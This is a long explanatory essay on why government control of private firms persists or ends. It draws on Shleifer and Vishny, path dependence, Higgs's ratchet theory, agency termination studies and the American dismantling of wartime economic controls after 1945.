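# What makes state control of firms last, and what ends it

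## What counts as state control of a firm, and when is it locked in?

State control of a firm is a government's power to decide what the firm does, or to veto its decisions, whether or not the government owns any shares. Governments usually take control in a war, a financial crisis or a security scare. Some give it up within two years, some keep it for decades, and some sell their shares but keep control. Unwinding means that private owners regain the power to make decisions, through sale, repeal, expiry or release.

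State control of firms in the United States has mostly been an emergency measure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America Incorporated* (2025) describes both Washington's takeover of industries in the Second World War and its 2008 stakes in banks, carmakers and insurers as temporary. By contrast, the second Trump administration bought into 40 companies in little more than a year, and Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, sees no exit strategy behind the purchases. OpenAI, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), has proposed giving the government a 5% stake, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

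### Deciding and profiting are separate rights

An ordinary share gives its holder a control right, which is a vote on what the firm does, and a cash-flow right, which is a claim on part of the profits. A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from its portion of the profits, whether or not the state is involved. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer, 1999) found that controlling shareholders of large firms in 27 wealthy economies typically had control rights that far exceeded their cash-flow rights.

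American officials who screen foreign takeovers decide who controls a firm by applying *§ 800.208 Control* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It defines control as the power to decide important matters at a firm, "whether or not exercised". Important matters include closing a plant, approving the budget and dismissing senior managers. The size of a holding matters little. In the rule's examples, an investor with 9% of the shares controls the firm because it can veto such decisions, while an investor with 20% does not because it has signed an irrevocable promise to stay passive.

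Why would a government want one right without the other? In 1994 the economists Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms*, offered an answer in the form of a small model. A politician wants a firm to employ L more people than it needs, at a wage w, because those people and their unions will support him. Private owners hold a fraction α of the firm's cash flow and the Treasury holds the rest. If the politician also sends the firm a subsidy t, the net cost to the Treasury is

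T = αt + (1 − α)wL.

In a fully state-owned firm (α = 0), the Treasury bears the whole extra wage bill in lost profit. In a fully private firm (α = 1), the Treasury pays only the subsidy, and shareholders bear whatever part of the wage bill it does not cover. Politicians in the model therefore prefer private investors to own the profits as long as they can still dictate hiring, but they never want to give up control. This rests on the bleak assumption that politicians serve interest groups and not the general public. Governments in the model give up control only after Shleifer and Vishny add political influence for taxpayers.

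### The forms control takes

- Ownership: the state holds most or all of the shares, and with them both the votes and the profits. Air France under state ownership is one of Shleifer and Vishny's examples (they call it notoriously overstaffed). The form is not dying out. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) counts 126 state-owned firms among the world's 500 largest in 2023, up from 34 in 2000.
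- Minority stake: the state holds some of the shares and may or may not get a say. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the board on most matters.
- Golden share: a share or charter right lets the government veto certain decisions however little of the firm it owns. The US government got one in June 2025 as the price of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. It covers closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad and changing the company's name or headquarters, as PublicSource reported.
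- Conservatorship: an official runs a private firm in place of its board and shareholders. A federal regulator has run the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac this way since 2008.
- Licence: the firm needs permission to make or sell something, and the government sets terms. Washington banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. By August it had reversed itself, Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* recounts, on condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD hand over part of the proceeds.
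- Directive: the government simply orders firms to do things. In both world wars, writes the economic historian Higgs, in *Government Growth*, the belligerents allocated raw materials themselves and took over parts of industry.
- Dependence on state contracts: the government is so large a customer that the firm can hardly refuse it. Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, in 2025 gave the Australian government information and veto rights over its own defence shipbuilding subsidiary, an arrangement described in the European Corporate Governance Institute's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*.

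The government's Intel stake gives it a claim on profits but, on paper, almost no power. Its golden share in U.S. Steel gives it power but no claim on profits, since the share pays no dividend, according to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*. If a foreign investor held the same rights, American officials applying their own test would very probably find control at U.S. Steel and probably not at Intel. The government has also used its power over the steelmaker. Within months, Trump invoked the golden share when the company planned to pause steelmaking at its Granite City plant in Illinois, according to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sam Shareholder*. In November 2025, Trump (2025) wrote to the company to appoint a Commerce Department lawyer to its board.

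Still, there is some reason to doubt that the government's stake in Intel is passive. The government also received an option to buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business, which makes selling that business less attractive to the other shareholders. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* notes that Intel warned investors in a filing that the state's holding reduces their governance rights. Trump had also called for the dismissal of Intel's chief executive before the government owned any shares, so any leverage he had then did not come from stock.

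The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), a standard that its mostly wealthy member governments have adopted, counts a firm as state-owned if the state has decisive influence over it by any route, including vetoes and, exceptionally, contracts. Influence through genuine regulation normally does not count. That seems the right place to draw the line, though licences can be hard to classify. A pollution limit that binds every factory is regulation, but an export permit that officials grant to two named companies in return for money is much closer to control. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* considers what would happen if the government began demanding shares in exchange for permits and contracts, which someone would eventually challenge in court.

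### Three outcomes

In a full exit, the government gives up both its shares and its power over the firm. The US government did this with General Motors, selling its stock at a loss of roughly $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

In a sale with residual control, the government sells some or all of its shares but keeps a say in the firm. In *Reluctant privatization*, Bortolotti and Faccio (2006) studied privatized firms across the OECD countries and found that governments often transferred ownership without a matching transfer of control. The date a government sells its last share can therefore be the wrong date to record as the end of control.

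The remaining outcome is that temporary control becomes indefinite. In a conservatorship, this can happen without anyone deciding on it. The OECD normally leaves firms in conservatorship off its list of state-owned enterprises, but only where the government's control has a "limited and well-defined duration". Once nobody can name an end date, the exemption no longer fits, even though the firm's legal status has not changed. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* proposes that governments set an exit strategy before they buy any stake, which would at least make this change easy to spot.

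### Why long control is not proof of lock-in

State control of a firm is locked in when ending it has become harder, for those able to end it, than it was at the start. Long duration is weak evidence of lock-in, since control may last because the reason for it lasts. For example, a state may run a water network for a century because no competitor can sensibly lay a second set of pipes, and it might still be able to hand the network over as easily as in the first year.

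The idea behind lock-in is path dependence. Loosely, the term means only that history matters. The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower sense, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative becomes harder. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. The mix of colours eventually settles at a ratio that nobody can predict in advance, and early draws affect that ratio far more than late ones.

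Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this behaviour in technologies, and each has a plausible counterpart in state control. Starting up is expensive, so a government that has already paid to build a supervising agency can carry on cheaply. People learn by doing, so after some years the officials know how to run the firm, while its former managers have gone elsewhere. Others coordinate around the arrangement. For example, lenders and suppliers write contracts that assume the state will back the firm. Finally, people act on their expectations, so investors who think the state will never leave do not prepare a bid.

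The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that serious lock-in should be rare, because if a better option exists, somebody can make money by moving people to it. Pierson replies that even if this argument holds for markets, it applies poorly to politics. No rival government stands ready to take over a badly run ministry, politicians rarely plan beyond the next election, and constitutions are designed to make existing arrangements hard to change. This is a persuasive reason to expect that arrangements become harder to leave over time, but it doesn't show that this happened at any particular firm.

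To illustrate the effect of rising costs, suppose that leaving would bring a constant gain of 30, in arbitrary units, while the cost of leaving starts at 20 and rises by 5 a year.

| Year of exit | Gain from leaving | Cost of leaving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | +5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| 10 | 30 | 65 | −35 |

A government is better off giving up control of a firm only in the first two years. If it plans to do so but waits until after an election, it can miss its chance even if nothing about the firm changes.

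At a second invented firm, leaving would bring a gain of only 10, because the war that justified control is still going on, and the cost of leaving stays at 20. After ten years both firms are under state control, and an observer who counted years could not tell them apart. When the war ends, the gain at the second firm rises to 30, which is more than the cost of 20, so the government gives up control. At the first firm the gain is also 30, but the cost is now 65, so control continues.

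The gains and losses that matter are those of the people who can end control. A sale may benefit taxpayers but ruin the minister who would have to sign it. Some economists also use "lock-in" more strictly than the definition above. An article on FindLaw limits the word to being stuck with something bad or shut out of something better. This distinction is useful because making exit harder does no harm if leaving would bring no gain.

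### Eight forces

Four forces tend to keep control in place:

- Constituencies, meaning groups inside or outside government that gain from control, will act to keep it, as the surplus workers in Shleifer and Vishny's model would.
- Sunk capability is staff, plant or knowledge built for one purpose, and since it has little value if sold or moved to another use, it creates the kind of switching cost that the economist Paul David, in work summarised in *Path Dependence*, traced to investment that is hard to reverse.
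- Secrecy stops buyers from pricing a firm's work and stops legislators and voters from judging it.
- Changed public expectations make control seem normal, which is part of what Higgs has in mind when he writes of a ratchet, the pattern in which state power grows in a crisis and afterwards recedes only part of the way.

Four tend to end it:

- Budget strain pushes governments to sell assets or to trade powers for loans, as Portugal and Greece did when they gave up their golden shares under the terms of their European rescues.
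- Visible inefficiency gives taxpayers a reason to object to control.
- Political change brings in leaders who owe nothing to the old constituencies, and Shleifer and Vishny expect conservative governments that answer to taxpayers to be the ones interested in selling.
- Foreign competition exposes protected firms to better rivals, and the OECD lists the globalisation of markets among the causes of restructuring in state-owned sectors.

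These forces are probably not equally strong. Visible inefficiency alone looks doubtful, since British politicians kept coal mines open for years while knowing which ones were inefficient. Expectations can apparently change fast. One might have expected Democrats to unwind Trump's stakes, but in January 2026 Daleep Singh, a Democrat and former deputy national security adviser to President Biden, said of industrial policy that "It's here to stay", a remark that DeHaven (2026) quotes with some dismay in *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*.

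### Telling the forces apart

Most cases involve several forces at once, so a single history can usually support more than one explanation. It helps most to compare similar cases with different outcomes. European golden shares allow this because one court put the same legal pressure on many governments. Between 2000 and 2013 the European Court of Justice gave 18 rulings on them, and only two arrangements survived. The European Corporate Governance Institute, drawing on work by Benjamin Werner, explains how governments responded. France gave up its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, but it could already screen foreign investment in energy. Britain gave up its shares in water and electricity companies, which sector regulators already oversaw. Germany and Italy had no such fallback and fought to keep their control. Governments gave up their shares where other powers could serve the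 same purpose, so control seems to have lasted because the reason for it remained, rather than because it was locked in.

The timing of a state's exit also helps explain why control ended. If a government holds a firm through years of known losses and sells in the month its lenders demand it, budget strain is a better explanation than inefficiency. If it sells soon after the danger that led it to take control has passed, with no crisis or election nearby, control was probably never locked in. Timing is misleading when events coincide, as when a debt crisis forces a sale and also brings down the government.

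Resistance to the exit from employees, suppliers and the supervising agency suggests a constituency, while resistance from a defence ministry that will not explain itself suggests secrecy. Both kinds of opponent will usually cite the original public purpose, whether or not they believe in it, so a useful test is whether they would accept a substitute that served the same purpose. In 2008 Germany gave up the state's right to appoint directors at Volkswagen and a cap on other shareholders' votes, but kept the rule that let the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions with 20% of the votes. A broad political coalition at home wanted to keep the special arrangements, and it is hard to tell whether it was defending a purpose that nothing else served or a benefit that its members enjoyed.

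## Do emergency powers over firms outlast the emergency?

The best-known theory of why crisis powers survive the crisis is the ratchet, which Robert Higgs set out at length in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. Two years before the book, Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, drew the ratchet as a line on a graph, with time along the bottom and the size of government up the side. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady growth appears as a straight line. A full episode has five stages:

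1. Before the crisis, government grows at its ordinary rate.
2. The crisis begins and government expands abruptly.
3. Government stays near its peak while the crisis lasts.
4. Government shrinks a long way, but stops above the level that ordinary growth would have reached by then.
5. Ordinary growth resumes from this higher starting point.

Suppose a government of size 100 grows by 2% a year. Ten years of peace would take it to 122. Instead, a war takes it to 200, and by year ten it has shrunk to 140. It is now about 15% larger than it would have been, and it will stay that much larger if it keeps growing at 2%. If it grows at only 1%, the peacetime path catches up after about 14 years, and the war has no lasting effect on its size. This is why Higgs treats the fifth stage as critical. His line already slopes upward before the crisis, so he does not claim that crises cause all the growth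 of government.

### Why give orders when you can buy?

A government at war has to spend more, but it could raise taxes and buy what it needs at market prices rather than fix prices or tell factories what to make. Higgs suggests that governments give orders because orders hide costs. Anyone can read a tax bill or add up the tax bills of a whole country, but hardly anyone can work out what conscripts would have earned as civilians, or what a mill lost by selling steel to the army at a fixed price.

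The usual defence of emergency control is that markets move too slowly. Higgs answers that the workers and materials did move, so moving them was physically possible, and that owners will supply things quickly if the price is high enough. He concedes that the necessary taxes might have been more than the country could pay. Still, his answer seems too hasty when a few months' delay could lose the war.

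### What stays behind

Laws passed in an emergency can remain in force after it ends. The 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act gave President Wilson power over dealings in gold and foreign exchange. It was still in force in March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt used it as the legal basis for closing the country's banks. Court rulings can also outlast an emergency. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law meant to avert a strike by, in effect, making railway companies pay higher wages. Higgs links that ruling to a 1934 decision in which the Court let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures, on the reasoning that "emergency may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power".

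Some agencies, or their powers, also outlast the emergency. The US government set up more than 5,000 mobilisation bodies during the First World War and scrapped most of the economic ones by the end of 1920. FEE's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999) reports that some emergency powers moved to the State, Labor and Treasury departments, while the War Finance Corporation switched to subsidising exporters and farmers and kept going until the mid-1920s.

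Higgs explains the persistence of controls mainly by changes in belief. Officials get better at running the controls, which become less irritating. Citizens see that the government can ration aluminium and still hold elections, so they take the old warnings less seriously. Higgs grants that people who benefit from the controls will defend them, but he doubts that this explains everything, because an ambitious politician could make a name by exposing them. If no politician tries, the public probably doesn't object to the controls.

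People also carry beliefs from one job to the next. History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) cites Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Many younger men who served in wartime Washington returned to law offices and universities with a taste for power and a circle of contacts, and some later directed American policy in the Cold War.

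In this theory, a crisis alone is not enough. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research centre at George Mason University, stresses that the ideological climate may check the government or encourage it. During the slump of the 1890s, for instance, President Cleveland kept the dollar tied to gold despite serious political damage to himself, whereas Roosevelt cut the tie in 1933–34. Higgs suspects that the gold restrictions of the First World War had made Roosevelt's decision easier to accept, a hypothesis he left for others to check in the archives.

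In most of these examples the government gave up control of the firms, but it could take control again more easily because the statute, the precedent and the experienced officials were already there. The examples therefore support a weaker claim than lock-in.

### What people will put up with

Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found that British government spending rose from 9% of national output in 1890 to 37% in 1955. It rose in jumps, peaking around wars, and stayed higher after each world war than it had been before.

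Peacock and Wiseman argue that people want more public services than they are willing to pay for, and that in quiet times the tax rate they will tolerate limits spending. A war makes much higher taxes acceptable. By the time it ends, people are used to the new rates, so the government can keep them and pay for things it had wanted all along. Peacock and Wiseman call this the displacement effect. They also describe an "inspection effect", in which wars expose problems that few had noticed. In the Second World War, for example, bombing forced the state to take over from voluntary hospitals, and people then wanted a public health service to continue.

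The jumps in government spending remained after Peacock and Wiseman took out price changes, population growth, war pensions, debt interest and finally all defence spending, so war costs alone don't explain the plateaus. They also found that in Parliament's debate on the first Conservative budget after the Second World War, members argued over who should gain from small tax changes and showed much less interest in why the total burden was so far above that of 1937.

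A debate of that kind is decent evidence that expectations had changed, since it shows what politicians no longer thought worth disputing. Measuring the change is harder. Higgs admits that researchers tend to measure ideology as a residual, the part of political behaviour left over after they account for people's interests. But the residual also includes the effects of any interests they overlooked. Higgs would rather search private papers and committee records to see who appealed to wartime experience, and count how often judges cited the emergency rulings.

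A more direct method would be to poll the same people before, during and after a period of control on whether the state should run a particular industry. Researchers would also need to ask about an industry that stayed private, because opinion drifts even without state control. They would have to separate approval from resignation, since a voter who thinks control is a mistake but expects it to continue may do as little to end it as one who likes it.

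Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied what governments did after growth crises in 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. They found some evidence that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. Changed expectations would produce this pattern, but so would policies becoming harder to end, even if nobody had changed their mind.

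### The trouble with Sweden

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, and still built one of the largest governments in the rich world. Bryan Caplan, who quotes the objection on Econlib (2014), once found it devastating. He changed his mind when he saw that Sweden had a wartime budget even though it didn't fight. During the Second World War, government's share of output rose by 25 percentage points in Sweden, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied in the comments that this increase did not move Sweden off its long-run trend, and Caplan answered that the trend had changed in the 1930s.

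Higgs prints figures that help to settle part of this. They show government spending as a percentage of gross domestic product:

| Year | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 1996 | 64.1 | 43.0 | 32.4 |

The First World War fits the ratchet pattern well. Government spending as a share of GDP doubled in Britain between 1913 and 1920 but hardly changed in neutral Sweden. The Second World War fits less well. From 1937 to 1960, the share rose by about 2 points in Britain and more than 14 in Sweden, which was again neutral. Sweden's share then rose another 29 points in twenty years of peace. Crises therefore seem to affect when a government grows much more than how large it ends up. This counts against the view that crises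 explain most of the growth of government, though Higgs never claimed that they did.

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, ran a statistical test on American federal spending since 1800. The raw figures show four ratchets, during the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. Once Holcombe allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the last, only the First World War and Depression ratchets were clear. Both occurred close to a change in the underlying growth of spending, so it is hard to say whether the crises caused that change or only coincided with it.

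Higgs argues that such tests measure the wrong thing. He distinguishes a government's size from its scope, the number of matters it tries to control, and from its power to compel. These can change years apart. Higgs notes that the Social Security Act of 1935 widened federal power at once but had no major effect on federal spending for two decades. In a complaint published by History News Network, he says economists overlook such changes because they leave no convenient series of numbers.

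O'Reilly and Powell (2015) tested this reply in *War and the growth of government*, which examined all wars from 1965 to 2010. They found that wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This is close to what Higgs would predict, and it is probably the best evidence in his favour.

Warren Samuels made a different objection, which more data would not answer. He argued that Higgs's whole account rests on an ideological view of law and the economy, and that it misjudges how far economic command extends. The worry is understandable, because property and contract law also decide who may do what with a factory, and Higgs counts only the newer, more visible orders as an expansion of command. The objection has less force for questions about a particular firm. People who disagree about the proper role of the state can still agree on whether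 a minister can stop the owners from closing a plant, because that is a question of fact.

*Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk 2025) introduces four papers from a symposium on the ratchet in *The Independent Review*, a journal from the free-market Independent Institute. The first paper, on nuclear weapons, adds the idea of "compounded" crises: the Soviet bomb gave the US government a new reason to expand before it had retreated from the measures it took against Nazi Germany. The second argues that expansion by either the United States or China is a crisis for the other, so neither gets much chance to retreat. In both cases, control may last simply because the danger has not passed.

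The third paper, which deals most directly with firms, studies Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that joined six private vaccine developers with seven federal sub-agencies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It finds that federal money for the vaccines continued after the emergency ended. But paying for a product falls short of controlling the firm that makes it. The fourth paper argues that people who profit from crisis measures also make the moral case for keeping them, so interests and beliefs are harder to separate than Higgs's scheme implies. All four papers set out to extend the theory rather than challenge it.

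### Do agencies die?

If emergency bodies never closed, that would largely explain the ratchet. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies in the federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. He counted 421 agencies across the two years. By 1973, 27 agencies had disappeared, about 15% of those that existed in 1923.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this method misses any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He built a new list of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 were gone by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

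The two studies differ less than the figures suggest, because Lewis counts an agency as dead if it changed its name, location and function together, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties, so the railway companies those duties covered still had a regulator.

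Lewis also estimated that an agency's risk of closing in a given year is about 67% higher when the president is from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. Agencies based on a statute have about half the risk of those created by executive action. Converting his coefficient gives agencies designed to be temporary more than three and a half times the risk of permanent ones. The effects multiply in his model, so a temporary agency created by executive order would be over seven times as likely to close in a given year as a permanent one based on a statute. His list starts in 1946, so it leaves out the agencies of the two world wars and the New Deal, which the ratchet is mainly about.

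An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians learn whether an agency works from its occasional failures, and that they wait for more evidence because closing one is costly and hard to reverse. The risk should therefore rise before it falls. In the data on post-1946 agencies, it peaks about five years after creation, whereas the traditional view was that it falls every year as an agency gains allies.

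Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be closed when the deficit is high, because a closure costs money before it saves any. The government has to pay severance to staff and buy off opponents. This may not apply to firms, since a government that sells a firm usually gets cash at once.

### A large government may control few firms

The ratchet is a theory about the size and reach of government, and neither measures how many firms a government controls. A government that doubles pensions grows without making decisions inside any company. Washington's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it some control over the company but takes almost nothing from the budget. Even the regulation in O'Reilly and Powell's study need not amount to control of any particular firm.

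Spending totals can miss state control on a very large scale. Peacock and Wiseman left Britain's nationalised industries out of their general statistics, partly because the figures for them covered only some of the years. In 1950 central and local government employed 13.9% of the working population, or 24.3% with those industries included. About one British worker in ten was in a nationalised industry that the main spending series did not cover.

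The United States nationalised its railways, telephones and telegraphs during the First World War and returned them to private owners within about two years of the war's end. According to FEE, the government had closed the wartime Railroad Administration by the end of 1920, but Congress kept much of the government's wartime involvement in the railway industry. Federal spending also stayed on a higher path after the war.

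## Why did American wartime control of industry end so fast after 1945?

The United States took far more control over firms during the Second World War than during the First, but most of it ended soon after the war, although the ratchet theory would predict that much of it would stay. By Higgs's count, the share of the labour force in the armed forces or working for them fell from 39% in mid-1945 to about 5% two years later. By then, nearly all the orders telling companies what to make and what to charge had also ended.

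### What the government controlled

President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942. It rationed steel, aluminium and copper among industrial users, and a munitions maker who ran short of steel could get an order compelling a mill to sell to him, as Henderson explains in *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* (2010). The government also banned the production of cars, refrigerators and bicycles. In 1943 the American car industry sold 139 cars, all from existing stock.

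The Office of Price Administration set prices, and from April 1942 it capped most goods at their highest price that March. Shortages followed, and the government rationed meat, petrol, shoes and many other goods.

Factories were a harder problem because manufacturers in 1940 did not want to build them. They had had idle capacity for ten years, and they remembered the abrupt cancellations and slow payments that followed the First World War. The government tried tax relief, then repaying builders in sixty instalments, but banks still counted the loans against a firm's credit. In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for plants itself and leased them to private operators, often with an option to buy when the war ended. Big business took to this plan at once, according to *Disposition of Surplus War Property* (Steinmeyer,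 1969). *Time* magazine put the corporation's holdings at about 1,000 plants, which had cost $6.8 billion. All the government's war plants added roughly a quarter to the country's prewar productive capacity.

| Control | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Materials (War Production Board) | January 1942 | Mostly in autumn 1945; the Board closed that November |
| Prices (Office of Price Administration) | April 1942 | November 1946, except for rents, sugar and rice |
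| Factories (Defense Plant Corporation) | August 1940 | Corporation dissolved in July 1945; plant sales continued until 1949 and beyond |

Private shareholders still owned the firms during the war, and private managers still ran them, so much of the control was easy to lift. When an official cancelled a steel order, the mill already had a sales department and a list of customers. Government-owned factories took years longer to transfer to private owners because the government had to find buyers.

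### An agency chief who wanted his agency closed

Officials disagreed about whether to lift the controls. *The Removal of War Production Board Controls on Business, 1944–1946* (Bernstein, 1965) traces the dispute through the agencies' files. Julius Krug, the War Production Board's chairman, wanted to lift them as soon as Japan surrendered. Chester Bowles, who ran the Office of Price Administration, wanted to keep some, partly so that factories would continue making cheap goods. Krug won, and in September 1945 he even went against the administration's policy by urging the House Appropriations Committee, in a closed meeting, to wind up the Board quickly.

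Businessmen also disagreed among themselves. Seven national organisations, including the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, applauded Krug. In July 1945 the carmakers asked the Board to drop all civilian priorities, the rankings that decided whose orders suppliers filled first, by the end of August. They knew that without priorities they could get scarce materials that smaller firms might otherwise have used. At least one small-car producer had just asked for priority help in finding steel. But Bernstein found no evidence that any national small-business association ever took a position. The firms with most to lose from the end of control didn't organise to keep it, so the Board never acquired much of a constituency.

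A common explanation is that many of the officials running the controls wanted to return to their companies. These were "dollar-a-year men", executives on leave who worked for the government at a token salary. The journalist Matthew Josephson, whom Steinmeyer quotes, watched them arrive in 1940 from General Motors, U.S. Steel and Standard Oil, in $200 suits. They had good jobs waiting for them, and those jobs would be better without a government board overseeing their companies. Agency staff usually need their agency to survive for the sake of their careers, but many of the senior staff here had careers elsewhere.

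This is probably right about the middle ranks, but it fits the men at the top badly. Krug, who pressed for abolition, had spent most of his working life in public utility regulation and at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Bowles, who wanted to keep controls, had made his money in advertising. Jess Larson, the last head of the agency that sold the war plants, told Congress in 1949, "I do not plan to spend my life in the Government," and said he hoped to practise law in Oklahoma. But he then ran the General Services Administration, the new agency that took over the unsold plants, for more than three years.

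Voters did not demand the first round of decontrol either. Bernstein found no poll about the Board's own controls, but he cites polls on price controls. Only 16% of Americans wanted those to end in August 1945, and 21% did in October, when 72% were opposed. Krug was dismantling the controls on materials in those same months.

### The fight over prices

The public did help to end price control, though it took another year. In June 1946 Congress passed a nine-month extension. President Truman vetoed it because he objected to the expiry date and to clauses that weakened the controls, and price control lapsed on 30 June. In the next few weeks food prices rose by 12.9% and meat prices by 29.6%. Henderson points out that part of this rise was only apparent, because under price control customers could not always find meat to buy at the low official price.

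Truman signed a second bill on 25 July, which brought the controls back with many exemptions and required the Office of Price Administration to close by 30 June 1947. Meat ran short again. By mid-September a Gallup poll found a majority against price controls, and in October Truman lifted the controls on meat prices. The Republicans fought that autumn's congressional elections on the slogan "Had enough?" and won both houses on 5 November. Four days later Truman abolished every remaining price control except those on rents, sugar and rice.

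The election may have settled when the controls ended, but it probably brought the end forward by months rather than years. Before the vote, the controls had an expiry date, the poll had turned against them, and meat had been decontrolled.

The swing in public opinion counts against the idea that people simply get used to control. After more than three years of price control, over 70% of Americans wanted to keep it, but within another year most did not. Support fell when the war was over but shops were still short of meat. Higgs's point that orders hide costs applies much less to meat shortages, which shoppers could see, than to steel allocations, which few voters ever saw.

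### Who got the factories

Congress passed the law on selling the plants in October 1944, while the war was still on. The first aim of the U.S. Congress' *Surplus Property Act of 1944* (1944) was to use the property effectively for the war. The law had 20 aims, according to the Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments' *Investigation of Surplus Property and Its Disposal* (1948). Officials were supposed to help small business, reduce the share of industry held by a few large companies and prevent excessive profits, without flooding the market. Officials told one committee after another that so many aims made a businesslike programme impossible, but the senators disagreed and blamed bad management.

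The leases were a more basic obstacle. According to Time, the 250 largest corporations operated two thirds of the country's manufacturing facilities in 1944, including $8.9 billion of federally financed plants that they had options to buy. These companies knew the machines, employed the workers and often owned the buildings next door.

During the war, a subsidiary of U.S. Steel ran three government-owned steelworks in Pennsylvania. The government had built them to tie in with the company's existing units, so they were of little use to anyone else. The subsidiary bought them for $65 million in cash. Time's *Big Steel Buys Again* reported that this, with the rent already paid, came to 73% of the original cost. The average for war plants was 39%. A company already running a plant could therefore buy it quickly and also pay well for it.

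The sale of the Geneva steelworks in Utah went less well. The plant had cost about $200 million, and officials put its depreciated value at $104 million. In May 1946 they awarded it to U.S. Steel, its wartime operator, for about $40 million plus the stocks on site. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers had advised in April that selling it to either of the two largest steelmakers would be inconsistent with the Act. Steinmeyer recounts that the attorney general, Tom Clark, suppressed their report, which came to light almost a year later. Colorado Fuel and Iron, a smaller rival, had weakened its case with an opening bid that did not look serious. In June it offered to match U.S. Steel's terms, but with $38 million on a thirty-year mortgage instead of in cash, and Steinmeyer found no sign in the files that anyone answered.

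Choosing a newcomer had its own risks. The largest factory in the world, a Chicago plant that Chrysler's Dodge division had operated, went to Preston Tucker, who had just founded a car company. He sent the government a cheque for $150,000 from an account that held two or three thousand dollars. Officials still let him keep the plant, with $24 million of machine tools inside, and for about ten months he paid them nothing. By mid-1949 his company was bankrupt and the government was waiting for a court to return the plant.

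By March 1948 officials had declared 1,257 war plants surplus and disposed of 770 of them, according to the Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments. The remaining plants had cost an average of about $5.8 million each, compared with $3.5 million for those already disposed of, so the big, awkward plants were left until last.

As for the social aims, Steinmeyer estimates that the 250 largest corporations controlled 65 to 70% of productive capacity before the war and received the same share of war contracts and, later, of surplus plants. Cain and Neumann (1981), in *Planning for Peace*, also conclude that concentration did not fall, although they see no reason why a war must always preserve or increase it. They argue that the time to pursue such aims is during mobilisation, and that doing so costs substantially more. This seems right, because by 1944 the government had already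 decided each plant's size, location and operator, and a law about selling the plants could do little to change that.

Francis Biddle, Clark's predecessor as attorney general, proposed a slower alternative, described in Time's *Wanted*. The government would lease out the plants for three to five years, then set a price based on the profits they had made. This might have raised more money and let in more bidders. But leases signed in 1945 would have run out between 1948 and 1950, when the armed forces were asking for plants back, so the state might well have kept some of those factories.

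### Confidence, and a comparison with Japan

Higgs (1999) offers a different kind of explanation. In his view, private investment had stayed low in the 1930s because owners feared what Roosevelt's New Deal reforms might do to their property. The war brought businessmen into the government and pushed the keenest reformers out. Investors came to regard even very harsh controls as temporary, and when the controls ended, they trusted the government enough to invest, which Higgs calls "regime certainty". Okazaki (2026), in *Recovery and Transition of the Japanese Economy after World War II*, calls Higgs's work an important exception in a field that has mostly ignored how countries left their war economies.

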